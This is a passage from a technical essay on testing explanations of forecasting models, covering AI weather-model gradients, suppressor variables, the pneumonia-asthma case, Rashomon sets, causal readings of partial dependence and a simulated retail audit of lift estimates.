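Tian and colleagues got a less favourable result for two other AI weather models. GraphCast is a neural network, while NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for the equations of motion with networks for clouds and other small-scale processes. The researchers first checked that the derivatives were correct. One check used the fact that, for any change δx₀ and any set of weights λ on the outputs,

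$$\langle M\,\delta x_0,\ \lambda\rangle = \langle \delta x_0,\ M^{T}\lambda\rangle$$

The two sides agreed to 15 digits, so programming errors or rounding are unlikely to explain what came next.

They then compared the sensitivities with those of MPAS-A, a physics-based model, at a point in the jet stream on 1 January 2022. A jet of 50 metres per second carries air about 1,000 km in six hours, so the temperature at the point should depend on conditions upwind, as it did in MPAS-A. GraphCast's temperature forecast depended on the earlier temperature at the same point and not on temperatures upwind, much like the network that forecasts station C by repeating its present temperature. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A. NeuralGCM's sensitivities had a sensible upwind pattern but were noisy at several heights.

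The humidity result is the weakest of these. Humidity affects the weather largely through convection and other small-scale processes, which the adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out, so some of the difference may come from that omission. The missing upwind pattern in temperature is harder to explain this way, because the adjoint does represent how wind carries heat.

Evidence from longer forecasts is more encouraging. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of at least 0.7 between the sensitivities of AI and physics-based models in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. They also found that GraphCast's sensitivities for a five-day forecast of Storm Pedro tilted upstream with height, as sensitivities from physical adjoints do. These findings can be consistent with the less encouraging six-hour results, because a false dependence at one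 point may dominate a six-hour test but hardly affect a correlation over a whole region, and because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained.

A gradient can be very useful for improving a model's forecasts and still mislead users about the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting conditions of its forecasts, cutting ten-day errors by 86%. This shows that the gradients are an excellent guide to GraphCast, but part of the adjustment may compensate for GraphCast's own faults. The adjusted conditions would be better evidence about the atmosphere if they improved a physics-based model's forecasts as much.

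### Correcting one variable and watching the others

Researchers can also test physical consistency without gradients, much as hydrologists did with metamorphic tests of river models. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) let four AI weather models run freely for 30 days, until their forecasts no longer resembled the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the models' temperatures with the observation-based record every six hours. Physics links temperature to the height of pressure surfaces, and height to wind, so errors in height and wind should shrink.

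| Model | Error in height, four latitudes | Error in west–east wind at 2°N |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66% to 82% lower | 52% lower |
| Prithvi WxC | 41% to 68% lower | 31% lower |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19% to 40% lower | 6% lower |
| GraphCast | From 5% lower to 162% higher | 8.5% higher |

GraphCast did worst, even after the researchers stopped correcting its 11 highest levels. When they corrected all 37 levels, it produced winds of nearly 1,900 metres per second near the South Pole.

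The height results are fairly clear because the physical link is direct. But an improvement does not prove that a model has learned how temperature drives wind, because temperature and wind patterns occur together and the model could infer one from the other by correlation. GraphCast's failure also may not show how it handles ordinary weather, since the test combines correct temperatures with unrelated winds, creating states that never occur. All the runs also began on the same date.

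Another difficulty is that either a strong or a weak response in tropical winds would have agreed with part of the literature. The usual balance between pressure and wind breaks down near the equator, so textbook theory would suggest little improvement there. Aurora improved more at 2°N than at 60°N. Diggikar and colleagues count this in its favour because a 1969 study by Charney and colleagues found that temperature histories could recover winds at all latitudes. However, a study from 2000 found that recovering tropical winds required unrealistically accurate temperatures.

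### What consistency with established dynamics can show

Comparing learned sensitivities with known dynamics is a good way to expose gross faults. An influence that comes from downwind, has the wrong sign or travels faster than any wave could is almost certainly wrong, and an expert can recognise it without an adjoint. Tian and colleagues identified GraphCast's stationary temperature signal as a fault in this way. A network with no such faults has passed a real test, particularly if its gradient shows details that experts would not expect from correlation or persistence.

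Consistency with known physics, like the sign tests of river models, is much weaker evidence that a gradient is the right size. A gradient twice as large as it should be would probably look right to any expert, but it would mislead someone deciding how uncertain a storm forecast is.

Disagreement with known physics also needs interpretation, because matching the physics may not be the right target for a model. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny errors in the atmosphere. They compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather that step forward by different intervals. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days despite lacking the effect, while the one-hour version, which showed something like it, gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. They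 argue that coarse training data leave out small, fast motions, so networks learn the average influence of those motions on large-scale weather without the errors the motions would amplify.

If they are right, a network that is given only coarse data *should* have smoother sensitivities than a detailed physical model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model is not necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a numerical model. SFNO's blurred version of the Xynthia maps could therefore be legitimate. This argument hardly applies to the convection networks, which were given the complete simulated state and compared with an adjoint of that same simulation.

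Where no adjoint exists, researchers can still check a few important sensitivities against a physical simulation. For El Niño, they could choose a pattern of change d in advance, such as a colder tropical North Atlantic, and run a climate model many times with and without it. If g is the network's gradient, the two should agree:

$$g \cdot d \approx \frac{\bar J(x + \varepsilon d) - \bar J(x - \varepsilon d)}{2\varepsilon}$$

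Here ε is the size of the change and J̄ is the Niño 3.4 index nine months later, averaged over the runs to remove random weather. The change should go into the last month of the network's input, so that no later month has to stay fixed. This would test the size of the effect as well as its sign, without requiring an adjoint. The climate model should preferably not be one of the 18 used to train the network, because the network may have learned its errors.

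## Finding the cause when explanation and expectation disagree

An engineer who checks an attribution against a list of written expectations will usually find at least one mismatch. The forecasting model may have learned something wrong, the attribution may be unfaithful to the model, the data may contain a pattern that is real but not causal, or the expectation may be wrong. Sometimes nothing is wrong, because the explanation and the expectation concern different questions.

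The checks below distinguish between these causes. The first takes a few minutes of thought, and the last may need an experiment.

| Step | Check | Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restate the expectation using the attribution's reference input and removal rule | The mismatch disappears | The two answer different questions | Decide which question matters and compute that score |
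| 2 | Test faithfulness, for instance by deletion | The scores don't match the model's responses | Unfaithful attribution | Fix or replace the method and leave the model alone |
| 3 | Refit without the input, with new seeds and with another kind of model, then compare errors on new data | The odd effect goes away and the errors don't rise | The model learned something wrong, or something the data don't require | Constrain the model or drop the input |
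| 4 | Find out who measured, treated or scheduled what, and compare places or periods with different habits | The effect changes with the habits | A real pattern that is not causal | Use the model only while the habits last, and never to decide whether to change them |
| 5 | Check where the expectation came from, and test a new prediction on fresh data | The effect holds and the expectation rests on little | Wrong expectation | Rewrite it before testing the next model |

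A mismatch can have several causes at once, so a result at one step is no reason to skip the rest. Step 3 won't reveal that a pattern comes from the way people collected the data, because such a pattern will help every kind of model on every test set drawn from the same records.

### An input unrelated to demand that the forecast needs

Suppose a forecaster needs to know demand, z, but the meter drifts. One instrument reads z + d, where d is the drift, and a second instrument reads d alone. Demand and drift are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With x1 and x2 for the two readings, the best forecast is

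$$f = x_1 - x_2 = (z + d) - d = z$$

which has no error at all. An engineer who sees the attribution may well object. The second reading has no correlation with demand, yet the model gives it as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign.

Dropping the second reading shows what it is for. The best forecast from the first reading alone is half its value, and the squared error rises from 0 to

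$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z - \tfrac12(z+d))^2\bigr] = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$$

So the strange attribution is faithful, and the model's reliance on x2 is useful. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable, because it improves a forecast by removing noise from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with age. A model that is given a patient's age can then account for whether a reading is high for that age. Yesterday's temperature plays a similar role in Hirose's load model.

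Three common ways of measuring importance give different pictures of the two readings. The table lists the squared error of the forecast under each.

| Procedure | First reading (z + d) | Second reading (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a model on this reading alone (error with no inputs: 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Refit without this reading (error with both: 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle this reading without refitting (error unshuffled: 0) | 4 | 2 |

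The second reading has no predictive value on its own, but removing it makes the forecast considerably worse. This pattern is typical of a suppressor, although two inputs that matter only together can also produce it. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, point out that no single score can show both whether an input is informative by itself and whether it adds anything once the other inputs are known. In their example, a random forest forecasts daily bike rentals from weather and calendar data. Shuffling and refitting rank its inputs differently, and neither ranking is wrong. The engineer who expected drift not to matter was thinking of the first row, while an attribution of the model is closer to the third.

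### Is credit for a suppressor an error?

Haufe, Wilming and several co-authors have argued for years that giving the drift reading any importance is an error. Under their proposed statistical association property, a method may give an input nonzero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome. The drift reading is not, so any nonzero score for it breaks the rule. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) call such scores false positives in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

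By this standard, most popular methods fail. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-input problem much like the one with the meters. Gradients, integrated gradients, shuffling, and both interventional and conditional Shapley values gave the suppressor a nonzero score. In the meter example, a day with z = 1 and d = 2 has readings of 3 and 2 and a forecast of 1. The interventional Shapley scores are 3 and −2, and the conditional scores are 1.25 and −0.25, so conditional draws shrink the suppressor's score but don't remove it. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all used the correlations in the training data. One of them scores each input by its covariance with the forecast, which is 1 for the first reading and 0 for the second.

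The argument is that people can misread importance scores. A doctor who sees a high score for age may reject a good model, or may conclude that age affects the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex can't tell from the score whether the model discriminates or removes a sex-related distortion from another input. Haufe and colleagues add that deletion tests can't settle the matter, because removing a suppressor does make forecasts worse, so methods that mark it as important do well on the tests.

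They also ask what it means for a model to "use" such an input, which helps clarify the disagreement. If the real drift changes, both readings change together and the forecast stays at z, but if only the number in the second field changes, the forecast moves by the same amount. Janzing and colleagues made this distinction between a quantity in the world and a field in an input file.

The second reading matters to an operator because the forecast depends on it. If the second instrument sticks at 0, the forecast becomes z + d and its squared error rises to 1, twice the error of a forecaster that never had the second reading. The operator would have had no warning from an explanation that gave the reading zero importance. The score of −2 is therefore correct as a measure of reliance, and is wrong only if someone takes it as a statement about what drives demand.

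The requirement also goes wrong when inputs matter only in combination. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone says anything about the outcome, so the rule demands a score of zero for both, though together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one input at a time is not enough. (Their own illustration, the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, doesn't work as printed, because the product is associated with each factor. The coins make the point properly.)

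Martin and Haufe now look for a remedy in causal knowledge. They imagine a patient who ate breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 135 after 60 units of carbohydrate means a 66% chance of diabetes. After 100 units, the same reading means a chance of about 0.3%, because the breakfast explains it. Ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore give a big breakfast a negative score. That is right as a step in diagnosis, and absurd as advice to someone who wants to avoid diabetes.

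Their version of the Shapley value *sets* the other inputs instead of observing them, which reduces breakfast's score to zero and credits breakfast's usefulness to the glucose reading. The method needs a causal diagram with no hidden common causes. It also fits new models to the outcome and never queries the deployed model, so it can't reveal a fault in that model.

The two sides disagree less in practice than the word "error" suggests. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, already distinguished two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the target. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, write that for image classifiers, "correcting" a model for using an input as a suppressor is neither necessary nor advisable, and may reduce accuracy. Someone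 who publishes an attribution can avoid most of the trouble by reporting each input's correlation with the outcome beside its score. Readers who see a high score beside a correlation near zero then know to refit the model without that input before drawing any conclusion.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known mismatch in health forecasting dates from the 1990s. In a large American project, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler program that learned readable rules had found that a history of asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

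In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) revisited the problem using records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. They fitted an additive model with 46 inputs and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, as the logistic regression of the 1990s had. A pattern that appears in a rule learner, a regression and an additive model is very unlikely to be a quirk of one of them, so the cause almost certainly lay in the data or in the doctors' expectation.

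The doctors still regarded asthma as dangerous. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the rule over and decided it was probably a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner.

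The model and the doctors were answering different questions:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{sent home}))$$

The model's use of asthma was correct for predicting who will die under the care that patients actually get. Insurers need that prediction, so Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. The same model was dangerously wrong for deciding whom to treat, because asthma patients' low risk depended on the treatment that the hospital would then withhold.

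The intensive care explanation is convincing, but the doctors offered it after seeing the rule, and none of the 46 inputs records that treatment. A good test would use hospitals that treat asthmatics less aggressively, where the protective effect should shrink or reverse if the explanation is right. Comparing asthmatics with other patients in intensive care would be less reliable. Most of the others are there because they are very ill, so asthmatics would look safe by comparison even if asthma raised the risk.

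Deleting the asthma input and retraining may not repair the model, because it could still learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also inputs. In an additive model, developers can instead set the asthma term to zero or a positive value without retraining. But they can't estimate from the records how large a positive term should be, because the records contain few asthmatics who went untreated. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect the same cause.

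The team on the 1990s project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had found, such as a low predicted risk for pregnant women who had received aggressive treatment.

Other odd shapes in the additive model reflected how staff recorded the data. The curve for heart rate hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently considered those rates normal and entered 0, as they had for 91% of patients. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure, meant that nobody had done the test or that staff assumed the result was normal. It lowered the predicted risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

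### A normal blood test at four in the morning

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) showed how much a doctor's decision to order a test reveals. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year to examine how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted three-year survival. For 233 of the 272, the presence of the test in a patient's record was associated with survival, whatever the result.

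For each kind of test, the researchers then compared two models that predicted survival. One used the result and whether it was abnormal, and the other used the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of that kind. Both also used the patient's age, sex and race. For 174 kinds of test, at least one of the models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of these (68%) the timing was a better predictor than the result.

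Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived less often than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. The survival rate was 85.4% for the 4 a.m. group, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test reflects a medical judgement that appears nowhere else in the record. Early-morning tests also come mostly from people already in hospital, but this explained only part of the difference.

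The hour's ranking above the cell count is not a bug, though a physician might suspect one. Using the hour is appropriate for identifying sick patients in those hospitals while doctors keep their habits, but not in a hospital with other routines or after a change of policy. If a ward began testing everyone at 4 a.m., the hour would no longer indicate illness and the model would raise false alarms. Moving a patient's test to the afternoon would also not save the patient.

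The 68% probably overstates how much timing would matter in a full forecaster. Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple, with one kind of test at a time, and timing would add less to a model that also had the diagnosis as an input. Their design is still a good template for step 4, with one model fitted to what people measured, one to when and how often they measured it, and one to both. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a more recent forecaster whose developers ran control analyses to measure how much of its performance came from testing patterns. The same split would suit retail data, because merchants schedule promotions for weeks when sales would have been strong anyway.

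### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

A mismatch can also be an accident of which model the developer happened to train. Statisticians call the set of models that fit almost equally well the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, define it by a tolerance ε on the error L of the best model f*:

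$$\mathcal{R} = \{\,f : L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(f^*)\,\}$$

Even a tiny tolerance can leave reliance wide open. Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature, each with an independent error of variance 0.01. Demand rises by one unit per unit of temperature, and influences that no input captures add a variance of 1. A forecaster that gives the thermometers the weights w and 1 − w has a squared error of

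$$1 + 0.01\,\bigl[w^2 + (1-w)^2\bigr]$$

The lowest possible value is 1.005, at w = 0.5, and every w from −0.21 to 1.21 comes within 1% of it. One model in this range gives the first thermometer a weight of −0.2 and the second a weight of 1.2, so it lowers its forecast when only the first reads warmer. An engineer who expects heat to raise demand would see a wrong sign, even though the model is accurate and the attribution is faithful. The two weights add up to 1 in all these models, so the expectation holds for temperature and fails only for a single thermometer.

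Three procedures reveal this kind of freedom, and they catch different things.

**Refitting without the input** shows whether the model can predict as well without it. Without the first thermometer the error is 1.01, so that instrument isn't needed for accurate prediction. Ewald and colleagues describe a subtler case. Their linear model explained 99.7% of the variance but had learned the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 for two nearly identical inputs unrelated to the outcome. The term cancels on real data, but shuffling either input broke the cancellation and made both look important. A random forest that explained 99.4% of the variance showed no such reliance on them. Refitting distinguishes a useless term like this from a suppressor, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse.

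But an input can affect the outcome even when refitting the model without it causes only a small loss. In the same data, the outcome is calculated directly from x4, and x3 is a near-copy of x4, so a model without x4 could still explain about 99.0% of the variance by using x3.

**Changing the seed** and retraining shows whether the model's reliance on an input came from chance in training. This test tends to understate how much that reliance could vary, because copies with the same design often learn similar solutions.

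The developer can also **compare model classes**. If a regression, a tree ensemble and a neural network all show the odd effect with similar errors, the developer should look at the data. If only one shows it, the developer should check that model first, as with the LSTM whose response to warming changed sign with the choice of training basins. The comparison can't show that a shared effect is causal, as the asthma rule illustrates.

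For simple models, researchers can examine the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) computed the lowest and highest reliance on each input among all the good trees for several datasets. In data on who would use a coupon for a bar, two inputs about how often a person goes to bars dominated in every good tree, so an expert who doubted their importance would have to dispute the data. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the inputs that count prior offences were very important to only some of the good trees.

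The number of good models can be large, and *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) reports 381 with comparable accuracy for predicting students' results on a single course. Developers may not need all of them, because *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) found that a sample gave estimates of reliance consistently close to those from the full set. But the sampled models all share one dataset, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that importance measured across a Rashomon set can be unstable when the data change slightly. Anyone who reports a range of reliance should therefore also resample the data.

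### When the expert should give way

Experts should be more willing to give up an expectation based on habit than one based on a physical law. Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model has picked up a pattern that people don't yet know.

A mismatch is a serious argument against the expectation when the attribution has passed faithfulness tests, the effect appears in several kinds of model and in data from other places, and nobody can trace it to recording, treatment or scheduling practices. Even then, the expert should ask for one new prediction that would fail if the old belief were right.

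In Caruana and colleagues' curve for age, the risk of dying from pneumonia jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that the first jump may come from retirement and changes in insurance or activity, and that the second may reflect different treatment of the very old or be an artefact. Caruana's later rule of thumb is that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human or policy effects. If retirement causes the jump at 67, the jump should come at a different age in a country where people retire earlier. Until someone checks this, a doctor has no reason to believe that the jump reflects a change in the body at 67.

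In the same study, medical experts had divided age and the other continuous measurements into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When the researchers trained their additive model on those ranges instead of the raw values, its AUC fell slightly, by about 0.01. The experts had the general trends right, but their ranges left out detail that was useful for prediction.

Documented cases of a field dropping a belief because of a forecasting model's explanation are hard to find. The pneumonia doctors kept their belief about asthma and learned what their records could and couldn't show about it. The closest case concerns blood glucose in intensive care. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers saw glucose levels rise and fall over 24 hours in the records of critically ill patients and at first attributed this to the body's daily rhythm.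 Later work showed that at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients, so the body's daily rhythm could not explain all of it.

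## Testing whether the model's stated effects happen in the world

Much of the evidence on whether the effects stated in forecasting models' explanations are real comes from retail, where experiments can be run quite cheaply. A retailer can withhold a promotion in a random half of its stores and compare sales. No hospital would send asthma patients home at random to find out whether pneumonia is really less dangerous for them.

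### When a model's answer is also a causal answer

A faithful attribution reports how the forecast changes when an input changes. Whether the world would change by the same amount depends on conditions that Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, borrow from causal inference. They start with partial dependence, which sets one input to a chosen value in every past record, leaves the other inputs as they were, and averages the model's outputs:

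$$\bar g(x_S) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_S, X_{iC})$$

Here g is the model, $x_S$ the chosen value and $X_{iC}$ the other inputs in record i. This is the interventional f(S) from the Shapley calculation, estimated from past data. It has the same form as the back-door adjustment, which gives the average outcome Y when somebody sets the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S, x_C]\,dP(x_C)$$

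The two agree if the model has learned the true average outcome for every combination of inputs, and if the other inputs meet two conditions:

1. None of them is an effect of the input in question.
2. Together they block every "back-door" path, which roughly means that they account for everything that influences both the input and the outcome.

Temperature has a fair chance of meeting the second condition in a demand forecaster. Expected demand doesn't affect the weather, and the calendar inputs include the hour and season, which affect both temperature and demand. The Great Plains regression went wrong because it accounted for the hour too late. The condition is much harder to meet for a shop price, because managers set prices using knowledge of local demand that is missing from the model's inputs.

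The first condition is easier to overlook. Yesterday's load is partly an effect of yesterday's heat, so holding the load fixed leaves only the heat's direct effect. Zhao and Hastie show how much direct and total effects can differ, using house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Houses further from the employment centres cost more, but when crime and the other inputs to a random forest are held fixed, the predicted price falls with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Buyers seem to pay more for a short commute and less for a house with the drawbacks of city living, such as crime. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows direct effects, and proposes separate plots for total effects.

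Zhao and Hastie say that such plots should not replace a randomised experiment, even when a model predicts well and the analyst can defend both conditions.

When the conditions fail, a model's explanation can get the direction of an effect wrong. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to predict which customers of a simulated subscription business would renew (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*). Its SHAP values linked larger discounts to fewer renewals, although discounts slightly raised renewals in the simulation. The sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who needed the product least, and the model had no input for need.

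The model also showed an effect for advertising, which had none, because advertising summarised two inputs that did affect renewals. The researchers corrected this error with double machine learning. They predicted advertising and renewals separately from their recorded common causes, then compared what each prediction left unexplained. The apparent effect of advertising disappeared. The estimated effect of the economy needed no correction, since the health of the economy varied independently of everything else, recorded or not.

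### A promotion in weeks that would have sold well anyway

Suppose a promotion truly adds 40% to sales, and an item sells 100 units in an ordinary week. The merchant runs promotions in weeks when log demand is 0.10 higher for other reasons, such as a local festival that isn't among the model's inputs. Promoted weeks then outsell the others by a factor of

$$1.4 \times e^{0.10} \approx 1.55$$

so the model learns that a promotion adds 55%. It overstates the lift 0.547/0.40 ≈ 1.37 times.

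| Week | Sales without promotion | Sales with promotion | True lift | Stated lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong week, as the merchant usually picks | 111 | 155 | 44 | 55 |
| Ordinary week | 100 | 140 | 40 | 55 |

In the strong week, the forecast of 155 units is exactly right, but the model splits those units incorrectly between baseline and promotion. No accuracy test on past promotions could reveal this error. It appears once the merchant moves the promotion to an ordinary week, when the model still forecasts 155 units but the shop sells 140.

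Prices suffer from the same problem. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, give a formula for it. Let β be the true effect of log price p on log sales, ξ the demand that the retailer anticipates and the data do not record, and δ how strongly the retailer lowers prices when ξ is high. When a model trains on such sales records, its slope comes out as

$$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}{\operatorname{Var}(p)}$$

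With β = −2, δ = 0.3, and standard deviations of 0.25 for ξ and 0.125 for log price, the slope is −2 − 0.3 × 4 = −3.2. The formula doesn't include sample size. When Hong and colleagues tested models in simulated stores, more data generally improved the models' forecasts, but under this kind of pricing it did not improve their predictions of what a price change would do.

Economists usually use an instrument, something that moves the price but has no other connection with demand, such as a supplier's cost. The researchers found that the results depended heavily on how they gave the instruments to a model. They regressed price on the instruments and the other inputs and gave the models the residual, the part of price the regression didn't explain. For TabPFN, a foundation model, this cut the error in predicted price effects from 0.094 to 0.052. When they supplied the raw instruments as extra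 inputs, the error rose to 0.193, which is worse than predicting no change at all (0.144). Yet TabPFN's sales forecasts were more accurate with the raw instruments than without any, so a developer comparing forecast errors would have kept them.

### The retail audit and its eight checks

Iyer set out to learn which of the usual checks on an explanation would notice errors like these. The audit defines lift with two forecasts. If x is the merchant's plan of prices and promotions, and x⁰ is the same period with every promotion off and every price at its regular level, then

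$$\text{baseline} = f(x^0), \qquad \text{lift} = f(x) - f(x^0)$$

The main model audited was a "world model", here a neural network that keeps a running state for each item in each store and updates it week by week under the plan. The network computes its own baseline and multiplies it by a lift factor. The other model was LightGBM, the tree ensemble, whose lift is calculated by running it twice.

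| Check | What it measures | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Whether baseline and lift add up to the forecast, and the lift is zero with nothing planned | Violations below 0.1% of the largest forecast |
| Randomisation | Whether lifts keep their ranking after parts of the network get random weights | Rank agreement below 0.5 after the first part |
| Seed stability | Whether retrained copies give similar lifts | Rank agreement of at least 0.7 |
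| Price direction | How often a deeper price cut lowers the forecast | Below 1% of steps |
| Actual sales | Whether forecasts match sales in planned weeks, in total and in ranking | Ratio of 0.8 to 1.25, rank agreement of at least 0.3 |
| Second model | Whether the lifts rank like LightGBM's | Rank agreement of at least 0.5 |
| Measured cause | Whether the response to a lasting price change matches a measured one | None fixed in advance |
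| Plan read-back | Whether the network's state retains the plan | None |

Iyer fixed the first six rules before seeing any results, then tried the checks on simulated stores. Eighteen stores in three price zones sell 20 items for 260 weeks. A promotion adds 40% to sales, a display adds 25%, and the two together add an extra 15%. Sales fall 15% in the week after a planned week. Elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% change in price, is −2.5 for temporary price cuts and −0.5 for lasting changes in the regular price. A 10% cut therefore raises sales by about 30% if temporary and about 5% if permanent.

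These stores came in two versions. Merchants planned price cuts, promotions and displays at random in one version, and more often when a hidden demand shock was high in the other. Iyer trained seven models in each version, including some with planted faults. Shuffling an item's prices across the training weeks prevents a model from learning price effects, and shuffling promotions and displays prevents it from learning their effects.

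### What each check caught

The table gives stated lifts divided by true lifts. The first figure in each cell is for random plans, and the second is for plans that follow demand.

| Model | Total lift | Promotion's part | Price steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, three seeds | 1.10–1.14; 1.33–1.40 | 1.04–1.08; 1.29–1.38 | 0%; 0% |
| World model, prices shuffled | 0.73; 1.09 | 2.00; 2.37 | 31.5%; 27.2% |
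| World model, promotions and displays shuffled | 1.10; 1.23 | 0.14; 0.06 | 0%; 0% |
| LightGBM | 1.09; 1.26 | 0.98; 1.07 | 7.6%; 9.9% |
| LightGBM, prices shuffled | 0.73; 0.94 | 1.95; 2.02 | 49.5%; 43.4% |

All four models with shuffled prices, counting both versions of the stores, failed the price-direction check but passed the check against actual sales. Promotions usually come with a price cut, so these models attributed the effect of the cuts to the promotions, and their forecasts for planned weeks were still about right. In the demand-following stores, the price-blind world model's total lift was 1.09 times the true lift, closer than the sound models' totals, because two large errors happened to cancel.

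**Shuffled promotions and displays.** When plans were random, this model passed every check on the total lift except randomisation. Iyer found the fault only by comparing the models' contributions input by input. Rank agreement with LightGBM was 0.29 for promotions and −0.17 for displays, while a sound world model reached 0.80 for promotions. Iyer added this comparison after seeing the first results, so it had no pass rule.

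**Promotions in strong weeks.** Nobody had tampered with these models, yet all three seeds gave lifts 1.33 to 1.40 times the truth while passing the checks on construction, stability, price direction, actual sales and agreement with the second model. Comparison with the second model, LightGBM, did not reveal the error because LightGBM had learned from the same sales records and its lift was also too high, at 1.26 times the truth. The world models also forecast better here than in the randomly planned stores, with an error of about 0.35 against 0.40, because a planned promotion signalled high demand. Some of the overstatement has another source, since the same design overstated lifts by 10% to 14% even with random plans.

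For lasting price changes, the world models' stated responses were −2.4 with random plans and about −3.2 with plans that followed demand, which is 4.7 to 6.5 times the true response of −0.5. The models had treated a new regular price as a temporary cut, and only the comparison with a measured cause revealed this error. LightGBM's stated responses were much closer to the truth, at −0.64 and −0.70, probably because its inputs included each item's recent prices.

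Iyer reran the demand-following stores eight times, changing one setting each time, and the world model's lift stayed between 1.23 and 1.42 times the true lift. The reruns also support the diagnosis that the model's estimates for lasting price changes reflect the effect of temporary cuts. When Iyer changed the true regular-price elasticity from −0.25 to −1.0, the model's estimate stayed close to −3. When Iyer changed the elasticity of temporary cuts from −1.5 to −3.5, the estimate went from about −2.2 to −4.0.

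Two of the checks also gave misleading results. One of them, weight randomisation, failed some sound seeds and passed some broken models because the world model's design determines much of the ranking. The model's lift is zero when nothing is planned and a multiple of the baseline otherwise, so popular items tend to get large lifts even from random weights. With every part of the network randomised, the lifts still had a rank agreement of 0.44 to 0.70 with the originals. Iyer stopped counting the check as evidence.

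LightGBM failed the price-direction check even with its real prices, although its total lift under random plans was only 9% too high. A tree ensemble's predictions change with price in steps. Each step reflects the weeks that happened to have prices in that range, so a slightly deeper price cut can produce a lower prediction. The check finds models that ignore price, but a failure may only mean that the model's response to price is uneven.

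Across all 14 models, the share of checks passed correlated strongly with how well a model ranked the true lifts (0.87) but only weakly with whether the lifts were the right size (−0.27).

### Choosing weeks and ordering stock

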